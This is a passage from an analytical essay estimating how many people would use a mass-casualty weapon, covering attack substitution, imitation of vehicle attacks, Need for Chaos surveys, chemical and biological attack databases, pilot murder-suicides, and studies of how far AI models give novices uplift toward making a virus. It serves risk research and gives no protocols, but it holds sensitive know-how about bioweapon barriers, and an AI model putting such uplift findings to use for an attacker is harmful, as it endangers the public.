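A later analysis combined five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention measures, the analysis found about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds. The overall change was not statistically significant. Screening may still have helped, since a count of incidents treats a kidnapping and a hijacked airliner as equal. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so their results are far from independent, and none covers the security measures that followed the 2001 attacks.

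When gas suicides fell in England and Wales, suicides by other methods can have offset only about a ninth of the drop, whereas other attacks seem to have replaced hijackings almost one for one. The most likely reason is that political grievances last longer than personal crises. Hijackers also had good alternatives, because kidnappings also provide hostages and publicity.

Like the hijackers, people who plan mass killing have a lasting aim, but their alternatives are much worse. A group that can't make a pathogen capable of killing a million people probably can't kill that many another way. It may fall back on bombs or guns, as Aum fell back on nerve gas when its biological attacks failed. Such substitutes still kill people, but far fewer. The hijacking evidence would be much more worrying if several mass-casualty options were similarly difficult, since closing off one would then send determined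 groups to the next.

Substitution also works in the other direction. If a mass-casualty option became as easy as a car bomb, groups that already used car bombs might switch to it without becoming more hateful. They would be more willing to use that weapon because it had become easier to use. *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) describes groups adjusting their mix of attacks in this way in response to government actions. But the groups in such studies were choosing between ways of killing tens or hundreds of people, and a group might accept all of those and still refuse to kill a million.

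### Vehicle attacks and imitation

Vehicle attacks became more common even though access to vehicles hardly changed. Hundreds of millions of people could have driven into a crowd at any time in the past half-century, but for most of that time very few did so deliberately. Jihadist propaganda recommended the method in 2010 and again in 2014. In July 2016 a man drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Over the next thirteen months, attackers used vehicles in Berlin, London, Stockholm and Barcelona.

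The method also spread to people who hated the jihadists or had nothing to do with them. In 2017 a man drove a van into Muslims near a London mosque, and a white supremacist drove into protesters in Charlottesville, Virginia. In 2018 a man who said he was angry at women killed ten people with a van in Toronto. These men were almost certainly not following Islamic State's orders, but they had all seen vehicle attacks in the news.

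This pattern is good evidence that publicity can raise the use of a method people already have, but weaker evidence that it leads people to kill who otherwise wouldn't. Some of these men might have used knives or guns instead, and tighter controls on explosives may have pushed others towards vehicles. Research on suicide has the same difficulty. In Germany, suicides by one method increased for about two years after a famous footballer died that way in 2009, then seem to have subsided, according to *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet negatively impacted suicide rates?* The increase suggests imitation, but many people had also just lost their jobs and savings in the financial crisis.

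Imitation would link access to willingness even if each person's character stayed the same, because more people would be able to copy each attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attack leads one holder in a million to carry out another. With 100,000 holders, an attack leads to 0.1 further attacks on average, those lead to 0.01 more, and the whole chain averages about 1.1 attacks. With 900,000 holders, each attack leads to 0.9 further attacks, and the chain averages 10. Nine times as many holders would also start nine times as many chains, so they would carry out 81 times as many attacks in total, which corresponds to k = 1. Beyond a million holders, each attack would lead to more than one other on average, and the attacks would tend to multiply until somebody stopped them.

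Such a chain requires imitators who can act quickly, so a button that killed everyone could never start one. Anyone with a driving licence could copy the attack in Nice the next day. Someone who wanted to copy a biological attack would still need the materials and the skill, and by then the authorities would be looking for imitators.

### The Zawahiri memo

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's ally and eventual successor, wrote a memo about chemical and biological weapons to al-Qaeda's military chief. He said that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them easily from available materials. The American journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled the city in 2001.

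If Zawahiri was right, Western officials and commentators who warned of the danger helped create it. Al-Qaeda later recruited people with scientific training and set up a small laboratory in Afghanistan. The memo is the closest evidence here to planned mass killing, because it concerns a real group choosing a mass-casualty weapon.

But the memo gives only one man's explanation, and he had a reason to cite the enemy's fear because he was trying to persuade a colleague to support a project. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies the year before, killing more than 200 people. It was already willing to kill on a large scale, so the warnings can at most have changed its choice of method. They had also made access look easier than it was, and the laboratory is not known to have produced a usable biological weapon.

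That mistake suggests that the formula should include how easy people believe a weapon is to obtain, since they decide whether to try on that basis. Talk of easy access can therefore increase the number of attempts well before it increases the number of people who have the weapons. Most of those attempts will fail. An exaggerated warning may even waste an extremist group's time, though the next group may be more competent.

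### Ćirković and the "Ye Wenjie effect"

Besides the weapon itself, government efforts to keep people away from it could change their willingness to use it. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues this in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world. He complains that Bostrom pays little attention to who belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He thinks people treat it as a fixed list of names, when its membership changes all the time, like that of the richest 1 per cent, and that it would be better to ask what experiences put a person on the list.

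His answer is totalitarianism, meaning both the practices of repressive states and the ideologies behind them. He suggests that some people become dangerous by embracing its contempt for life, as Spanish fascists did with their slogan "Long live death!", while others suffer under it and come to despise humanity for allowing it. He proposes that totalitarianism has radicalized a significant fraction of the residual, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect.

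Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution she sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade. Later, at a secret military radio station, she receives a message from another planet warning humans not to reply. She replies anyway and invites the aliens to invade, then murders her husband and her superior to keep her reply secret.

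Ćirković finds the portrayal so persuasive that he recommends using it as a scenario for studying global risks. It vividly shows how someone might come to want humanity conquered, but it is fiction, and the paper offers no data on real people. Millions lived through the Cultural Revolution, and hardly any are known to have turned against humanity. Even in the novel, as Ćirković mentions, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism.

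Real cases give the idea little support either. Linkola lived in Finland, Kaczynski and the Columbine killers in the United States, and Aum's members in Japan, all democracies. This list could be biased, because repressive states may hide or imprison their own potential mass killers, but it does show that people can develop such wishes without living under a dictatorship.

There is better support for the milder claim that harsh measures can produce more ordinary terrorists. Gaibulloev and Sandler find that many counterterrorism policies have had unintended harmful effects, partly because terrorists shift their attacks and partly because the policies provoke a backlash. But ordinary terrorists are very different from people who would destroy civilization.

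Ćirković's most important point is about a vicious circle in which governments watch people more closely as dangerous technology spreads. Heavy surveillance drifts towards totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people and gives governments a reason to watch everyone even more closely. In the formula, a rise in E would push up P through the government's reaction. He hopes that deradicalization programmes could break the circle. His intuition is that people who turned against humanity because they hated tyranny might be easier to win back, since they began with a moral objection.

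Whether the circle would leave the world more dangerous depends on how well the surveillance works. Surveillance is most likely to backfire when it is harsh enough to make enemies but misses many of their attempts. If it stopped half of all attempts but doubled the number of people willing to make one, nothing would have improved. If it stopped 99 in every 100, the number of willing people would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the benefit.

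## How many people would press it: surveys, attacks and people already trusted with many lives

Whether surveillance and other precautions do more good than harm depends partly on how many people are willing to use a doomsday button. Sotos and Bostrom both had to assume an answer. The closest available evidence comes from surveys, records of attacks with much weaker weapons, and the behaviour of people such as airline pilots, who can already kill hundreds of strangers in a few minutes.

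### The "Need for Chaos"

Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, surveyed 10,921 Americans in eight online studies between February 2018 and February 2022. Their scale measures how far people agree, from 1 to 7, with seven statements. One is "I think society should be burned to the ground". Another, closer to the doomsday button, describes fantasizing about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again.

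The three political scientists call the attitude behind these answers a Need for Chaos, a desire to start anew by destroying the established order. They found it mainly in people who take risks to gain status and feel that society has pushed them aside. Most participants scored low. In the first study, of 1,004 people, the average was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. High scorers were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians, even those of their own party, but sharing a rumour is far less extreme than mass murder.

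Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, put the same statements to 12,250 people in four countries and sorted them into groups by the pattern of their answers:

| Group | US | UK | Canada | Australia | Average agreement (1 to 7) with the statement about wiping out most of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Chaos | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% | 1.3 |
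| Rebuilders | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% | 3.5 |
| Medium Chaos | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% | 3.7 |
| High Chaos | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% | 6.1 |

PsyPost (2022) quotes the researchers' reassurance that many of the roughly 20 per cent who seem to want chaos imagine rebuilding society's institutions without violence. Rebuilders leaned towards tearing institutions down but hardly ever felt like destroying beautiful things. People in the High Chaos group agreed strongly with nearly every statement, including that they got a kick out of natural disasters abroad.

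The statement describes a fantasy in which nature kills most of humanity and some people survive, so someone can agree with it without intending to do anything. Agreement therefore doesn't show that 5 per cent of American adults, about 13 million people, really want most of humanity dead. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, found that answers to the scale reflected two related attitudes, enjoyment of destruction and a wish to rebuild, and grouped this statement with the second. Their 817 participants gave it an average of 1.6 out of 7, and at least half chose the lowest answer. The researchers recruited German speakers from a website that pays research participants, so the sample does not represent any country.

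High scorers in the German study were also more likely to think political violence could be justified (a correlation of 0.48) and to say they would break the law or use violence for their group (0.35). Both correlations are moderate and come only from questionnaire answers.

### Careless answers and flexible counting

Agreeing with any of the seven statements counts towards chaos, so someone who agrees with everything out of habit would land in the High Chaos group. Petersen and colleagues checked for this by adding two statements in favour of order, and the distribution of scores hardly changed. But in the German study, answers to those two statements were only weakly related to answers to the other seven. Bertrams and Krispenz think the added statements measure something else, such as a lack of interest in rules.

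Some people don't take surveys seriously. In the American and British samples, members of the Medium Chaos group tended to admit that they didn't, and Arceneaux and colleagues mostly set that group aside. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* reports the strange result that people with postgraduate degrees were the most likely to agree with anything. The result recurred on the same online survey platform but disappeared in a larger, better-quality panel. The researchers blamed inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and found that questions designed to catch them did not fully solve the problem. Survey quality may also affect the comparison between countries, because one company surveyed the United States and Britain and another surveyed Canada and Australia, where the High Chaos group was larger.

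Headline figures also depend on what counts as agreement. In Verasight's *More reject than embrace the urge to let U.S. institutions 'all burn'* (2025), 7 per cent of 1,000 Americans strongly agreed that thinking about the country's institutions made them want to "just let them all burn". The share rises to 29 per cent when everyone who agreed at all is counted, and to 57 per cent when everyone who did not disagree is counted. A widely repeated figure of about 40 per cent also includes everyone who did not disagree, as the podcaster Zachary Elwood's description of an interview with Arceneaux shows (Elwood (2021), in *Why do some people want to watch the world burn?*).

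Results also vary with the wording and timing of the question. MPR News' *1 in 5 say ‘let them burn’* (2024) reported that 21 per cent agreed with almost the same sentence five months before Verasight found 29 per cent. A presidential election took place between the two surveys. Raw Story's *Trump's hardcore fans crave 'chaos'* (2019) reported that 24 per cent agreed in the researchers' early work that society should be "burned to the ground". Verasight's *About seven in ten reject the idea* (2025) found that 14 per cent agreed, fewer than a third of them strongly.

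Much of what these questions measure seems to be ordinary political anger. Psychologists at the University of Delaware put several of the same statements to 1,600 Americans in early 2025. In *A need for chaos powers some Americans’ support for Elon Musk* (Cobb County Courier, 2025), they linked the answers to support for cutting the federal government, which is a legal and fairly common political opinion.

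### Asking about extinction itself

Few surveys mention human extinction, and those that do mostly ask what people think of it. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants thought preventing extinction should be a priority and deserved far more resources, though the typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent. The result is reassuring about most people, but the danger comes from the exceptions, and an average doesn't show them.

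In *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), YouGov asked Americans to imagine that everyone in the world must privately press a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Sixty-four per cent chose blue and 19 per cent red. Pressing red guarantees one's own survival, and nobody would die if everyone did it, so the 19 per cent are mostly cautious or distrustful people rather than would-be killers.

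No representative survey seems to have asked people whether they would end humanity if they could. Even a good survey would be of little use for studying people as rare as those Bostrom worries about. Suppose that one person in a million would press the button, and that 2 per cent of respondents say yes as a joke or without reading the question. The survey would then get 20,000 false yeses for each real button-presser. Even if nobody answered carelessly and all 1,000 respondents in a survey said no, the true share could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 in a million. Researchers would need about three million honest refusals in a row to be reasonably confident that the share was below one in a million.

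### What attackers have done with unconventional weapons

Attacks are better evidence of willingness to use these weapons than survey answers, because attackers took real risks. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced a database of 517 events between 1990 and 2017 in which non-state groups or individuals sought or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) describes an expanded set of 593 events up to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and the rest were plots that the authorities stopped or the plotters gave up.

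| Motive | All events | Attacks or attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 |
| Ethnic nationalist | 126 | 56 |
| Unknown | 60 | 45 |
| Cult | 44 | 27 |
| Probably criminal | 43 | 12 |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 |
| Animal rights | 11 | 8 |
| Environmental | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 23 | 12 |

Cults and environmentalists, the two categories most likely to include people who want the world to end, account for about a tenth of the attacks. Aum Shinrikyo caused the surge in the early 1990s. At least 43 per cent of the attacks took place in or around an insurgency, where fighters mostly used chemicals as another weapon against an army. Every attack recorded since 2021 was in Ukraine or Russia. This supports the view that most people who use such weapons have goals that require some people to survive.

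The attacks were also much less deadly than the weapons' reputation suggests. Only 65 are known to have killed anyone by chemical, biological or radiological means. All 284 attacks together killed at least 546 people in 35 years, about two per attack, although the true number is probably higher because many reports give no figures. That is fewer than the thousands that a single mass-casualty attack would kill. Only 28 attacks used a biological agent, and all those used since 2011 have been toxins, which cannot spread from one person to another.

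Criminals with no cause can be more dangerous than committed extremists. A companion database of 541 people who used or sought such weapons since 1932 includes 12 whose plots killed five or more people each, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Some of the criminals Binder studied harmed members of the public to punish an employer or a business rival, and some caused large numbers of casualties through ignorance or indifference. Such people may use a weapon without caring how many people it kills, even though they do not want the world to end.

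The counts depend on what governments reveal. Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two others in the whole period. The United States has the most recorded events, partly because its courts publish so much. Events have generally become rarer since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten, although plots can take years to become public.

Nobody can calculate P from these figures, because nearly all of these people lacked access to anything that could kill thousands. A low count could mean that few people are willing or that the weapons are hard to get. The abandoned plots suggest that difficulty is at least part of the reason. In at least 12 of the 32 that Binder knows of, the plotters still wanted to kill and went on to plan an attack with conventional weapons.

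### Pilots who crash their own airliners

Hundreds of thousands of people have been airline pilots, and any of them, alone at the controls, could have killed everyone on board without money, special materials or accomplices.

Five crashes since 1990 are widely attributed to a pilot acting deliberately: Royal Air Maroc Flight 630 in 1994, SilkAir Flight 185 in 1997, EgyptAir Flight 990 in 1999, LAM Mozambique Flight 470 in 2013 and Germanwings Flight 9525 in 2015. The five pilots killed 543 other people, almost exactly as many as are known to have died in all 284 attacks in Binder's database. The crashes illustrate how much access matters, since each pilot's job already gave him control of an airliner.

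A yearly rate requires an estimate of the number of pilots. CAE, a company that trains them, put the number of active airline pilots in 2017 at about 290,000, and there were far fewer in 1990. Assuming an average of 200,000 over the 36 years from 1990 to 2025 gives 7.2 million pilot-years. The rest is arithmetic:

5 crashes / 7.2 million pilot-years ≈ 1 in 1.4 million per pilot per year

The causes of some of these crashes are disputed. Indonesian investigators reached no conclusion about the SilkAir crash, but American investigators thought it was deliberate. Egypt has always rejected the American finding that a co-pilot's actions brought down EgyptAir 990. Counting only the Mozambican and German cases, the rate would be about one in 3.6 million. Adding two more suspected cases to all five, the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 in 2014 and the China Eastern crash of 2022, would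 make it about one in a million. Even if all five cases are certain, the number is so small that it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 4.4 million to one in 600,000.

The central estimate for pilots is about seven times the rate of one in ten million that Sotos used for his 180,000 geneticists. At the pilots' rate, the median survival time in his example would fall from 39 years to between five and six.

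But pilots are a poor guide to P. Airlines and doctors screen them, so people chosen at random might be more dangerous. A pilot can also act within minutes, before a passing crisis ends. And nobody knows whether a person who would kill 150 strangers would also kill eight billion people, including everyone they love.

The difference in motive may be the most important. Where investigators have established a motive, these pilots seem to have wanted to die, and the passengers died because they were on board. Very few suicidal pilots do even this. If airline pilots killed themselves at a rate of five per 100,000 a year, roughly half the rate for the world's population, about 360 would have done so since 1990. Five of them, or about one in 70, would have done it by crashing an airliner full of people.

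### Germanwings and the two-person rule

Screening could have stopped Andreas Lubitz, the Germanwings co-pilot. He had interrupted his training because of severe depression, and the authorities later gave him a medical certificate with a special condition. French investigators found that he fell ill again in the months before the crash and saw several doctors, one of whom recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. None of the doctors alerted the aviation authorities, and Lubitz hid his illness from the airline. On 24 March 2015 he waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps.

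Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out. On this flight, the stronger door helped an insider by keeping out the one person who could have taken back the controls.

Three days later the European Union's aviation safety agency recommended that two crew members be in the cockpit at all times, as American rules already required. A flight attendant would come in whenever one of the pilots left. In 2016 the agency let airlines decide for themselves after assessing the risks, and German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. They argued that the rule did not make flying safer, because it meant opening the door more often and letting more people into the cockpit.

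A second person cannot always prevent a crash. The captain of EgyptAir 990 got back to his seat and tried to save the aircraft, but failed. The years without another crash like Germanwings don't show whether the rule helped. There were only five such crashes worldwide in 36 years, so a single continent could easily go decades without one.

### Nihilistic violent extremism

In 2025 the FBI began to use the category "nihilistic violent extremists", which sounds much closer to the people who would press a doomsday button. Court documents define them as people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hatred of society at large. They want to make society collapse by spreading indiscriminate chaos and destruction.

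In May 2025 the bureau had more than 250 such investigations linked to 764, an online network whose members blackmail children into harming themselves and making sexual images. In September the bureau's director, Kash Patel, told senators that it had about 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations, a large share of them into nihilistic violent extremism.

Critics find the category confusing. Its definition requires political, social or religious goals, although nihilism usually implies having none. It can also group neo-Nazis who hope for a race war with teenagers who abuse children for status, which may hide the role of far-right ideas. Because the category is new, a rapid rise in cases could partly reflect investigators relabeling people they would have pursued anyway.

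The case numbers are an even weaker guide to P than the surveys. Most known cases linked to 764 involve terrible crimes against individual children, with no sign that the offender had the means or a plan to kill thousands. Hatred of society may make someone more willing to kill on that scale, but nobody has followed such people long enough to find out how many would.

### The Palm Springs bombing

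The bombing of the Palm Springs fertility clinic on 17 May 2025 is more relevant, because the beliefs of the attacker, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus, did point towards extinction. He left recordings objecting that nobody consents to being born. Followers of efilism discuss a "big red button" that would end all conscious life, and many say they would press it. No patients were at the clinic when Bartkus's car bomb exploded, and the stored embryos survived.

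Prosecutors accused a second man, Daniel Park, of supplying Bartkus with material for explosives. They said Park shared Bartkus's beliefs and had stayed at his home earlier that year. Park died in custody in June 2025, before trial. If the accusation was true, two people with an extremely rare belief found each other and worked together, which Kallenborn and Ackerman reasonably thought would be difficult. The internet may have made that kind of recruiting easier than it was for Aum, which had to build a religion first.

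Even so, Bartkus attacked one building with an ordinary explosive. He may have chosen this attack because it was within his reach or because he wanted to make a point about birth, so we can't tell from it whether he would have used a weapon that killed everyone. If he would have, he is one case among several billion adults.

### The range the evidence allows

Counting the people who have used violence because they wanted humanity to die out gives a rough lower limit for P. Very few are known. Suppose, generously, that there have been ten since 1990. The world has averaged about 4.5 billion adults over that period, or some 160 billion adult-years, so the rate is one in 16 billion per adult per year. P is probably higher, since someone who would press an easy button may never attempt anything difficult.

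The pilots give a rough upper figure for P of about one in 1.4 million. Most of them probably would not have wanted everyone to die, so P should be lower for a button that ends the world, at least if its holders resemble pilots. P could be higher if the holders had sought the weapon out, or if it killed only their enemies.

These two figures differ by a factor of about 11,000. If a million people had the button, the median time until somebody pressed it would be one year at the higher figure and about 11,000 years at the lower one.

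More years without an attack would narrow this range only slowly. If no holder uses a weapon during N holder-years, we can be 95 per cent confident that P is below about 3/N. Suppose that 1,000 people had been able to end civilization for the past 30 years and none had done so. That would show only that P was probably below one in 10,000. The same 1,000 people would have to go 30,000 years without doing so to show that P was below Sotos's one in ten million.

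## How far AI and biotechnology have widened access

No one outside governments is publicly known to have a weapon that could kill millions of people. But biotechnology has made parts of the work of making one easier over the past few decades, and many biosecurity researchers worry that AI will make much more of it easier, for far more people.

Someone who wanted to start an epidemic would need five things: knowledge of what to do, the hands-on skill to do it, the materials, enough organization to keep a long project going, and a way to deliver the result. Having four of the five would not amount to access. Researchers use the word "uplift" for the gain in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from a tool, and they usually measure it by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. They have studied the five needs very unevenly:

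| Need | What researchers have tested | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | People solving biology problems on a computer | Large gains for novices |
| Hands-on skill | Novices doing laboratory tasks | No clear gain with models from mid-2025, perhaps a modest one |
| Materials | Models' advice about obtaining them, but hardly ever anyone's success | Unknown in practice |
| Organization | AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks on a computer | Expert level on some tasks |
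| Delivery | Almost nothing that anyone has published | Unknown |

Some barriers fell without any help from AI. DNA synthesis was once confined to specialized facilities, but many companies now sell it as a service (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). In 2017 a small biotechnology company made horsepox virus, which is harmless to people but belongs to the same family as smallpox. Kallenborn and Ackerman give this as an example of deskilling, and cite a US National Academies study that acknowledged that scientists could in time overcome most, if not all, of the obstacles to modifying and creating pathogens. But the company had professional scientists, and a lone extremist without such expertise could do little with cheap DNA.

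### Knowledge

Early tests found that language models gave people little extra help. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 produced at most a mild gain in accuracy, which was not statistically significant. In a RAND exercise, attack plans written with a model's help were not significantly more workable than plans written without it. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

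Later results are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often scored higher still, so many novices would have done better by copying the model's answer.

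One of the tests asks how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices using AI models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. A novice who scores 28 per cent still gets nearly three-quarters of the answers wrong. Test questions also come from someone who knows which problems matter. A person planning an attack would have to identify those problems alone, with nobody to check their answers.

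Some chatbot conversations have alarmed experts who test models for AI companies. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, quotes the Stanford microbiologist David Relman as saying that a chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Neither claim shows how much a novice would gain. Relman could recognize the dangerous parts of an answer, but a novice might not be able to tell them from the mistakes.

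Some specialized models can also produce designs that no human has thought of. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on DNA to design 16 working viruses that infect and kill bacteria. These viruses are no threat to people. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and experiments confirmed that it worked. Such a pathogen would also need to spread easily and withstand the immune system, among other things. Montague argues that nobody can judge these properties from a design alone, and that argument applies to AI designs too.

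### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from a trial that Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks attempting tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other half had only the internet.

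The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). This surprised most of the specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. The forecasters expected 27 per cent of the people with models to succeed and 12 per cent of those without them.

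The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Among people with models, 69 per cent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55 per cent of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have had any effect from cutting success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

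Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, participants with access to models came to have a lower opinion of them, while those without access grew more convinced that a model would have helped. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

### Why the trial leaves the question open

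Only nine people finished in total, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the main result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect, rising to 73 per cent if they had tripled the odds. The trial is therefore good evidence against an enormous effect but poor evidence against a doubling. A doubling might be worrying if millions of people had access to the models.

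The study also omitted much of what a real attacker would face. The organizers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. They worked with a virus that does not cause disease and did not have to deliver anything. Because the tasks were easier than a real attack, even a large uplift would not have shown that novices could carry one out.

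Other features of the trial could have led it to understate how much AI can help. Two in five of the people with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and someone with a strong motive might spend longer learning to use the tools. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, AI companies released four new leading models during the trial, so the models tested quickly went out of date. A METR researcher who worked on the trial values the result because it led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, and because it set a baseline for what novices can do, which experts had disagreed about.

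*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what an AI safety evaluation measured and which claims it can support. The eight-week evaluation measured whether beginners could learn separate skills in a well-stocked laboratory using models from mid-2025. It supports the claim that those models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in that time, but not claims about how many people have access to a mass-casualty weapon or what newer models can do.

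### The dispute over practical skill

Sceptics think the trial confirmed their existing belief that people learn laboratory work from other people. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI argues that skill at the bench comes from hands-on mentorship and cannot come from reading the entire internet. The virologist Michael Imperiale similarly argues in Hindustan Times that knowing why a delicate experiment failed, and how to fix the next one, is a skill people cannot learn from a textbook.

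In a second essay, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that if an attack has seven steps, each with an even chance of working, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of success. She thinks AI helps substantially with getting started but much less with the physical work that follows, so the overall odds stay very low.

Her conclusion depends on AI helping with only a few of the steps. The trial's unrounded estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. If it did the same for all seven steps, each would have a 71 per cent chance of success and the whole plan about 9 per cent, almost twelve times the original figure. However, the trial found no sign that gains multiply in this way. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made completing the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, a slightly smaller gain than for a typical task.

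Some researchers think the sceptics have blamed poor manual skill for failures that bad advice caused. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at RAND and at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. They looked at a task that participants had to plan on a computer before carrying it out by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 participants with access to models as getting a key part of the plan right, but only 12 of them succeeded in the lab, which seemed to show that most of them lacked the manual skill.

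According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 56 had used a plan that could have worked. The others had not, often because a model had given them wrong advice. Among the 29, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among all 56. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If they are right, repeating the trial with current models could show much more uplift.

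This is a good reason to doubt that manual skill explains most of the failures, but it doesn't make manual skill unimportant. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 people failed. Those who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work. If so, correcting the others' plans would not have given them the same success rate. It is also easier to show that a new model gives a right answer than to show that a beginner can act on it.

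The same gap weakens a claim from another analysis, reported by Chan and colleagues, that critics of AI risk overstate the practical barriers. The analysis shows that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. A novice needs accurate guidance to succeed, but the trial's cell-culture results suggest that much else is involved, such as noticing that a dish looks wrong before asking a model about it.

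Those results also pose a problem for the sceptics. Experts had expected beginners to find cell culture hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded. Parts of the practical barrier may be lower than experts believed, with or without AI, and the videos that both groups preferred have been available for years.

### What developers report about newer models

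No published laboratory trial has tested novices with a model from 2026. The existing trials test only planning. In Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates who used the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise, compared with 0.37 for those who used only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable.

The AI company Reflection was more reassuring in November 2026, concluding that neither its new model, Beam, nor the Chinese model Kimi K3 offers material uplift to novices. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used one of the two models to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Judges checked the plans for 14 things they would need to work in a laboratory. Reflection cited the small sample and one extreme result as reasons for not concluding more. But a small sample with an outlier cannot establish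 that uplift is absent. Comparing two models also shows only which one helps more, and both might help a great deal. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

Developers set capability thresholds for adding protections. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution. Anthropic's earlier tests had found no significant uplift, but by then it had measured a larger effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

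Anthropic made stronger statements in 2026. In June, it wrote in the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it judged that the model had crossed the threshold for existing kinds of weapons, but not the one for novel weapons.

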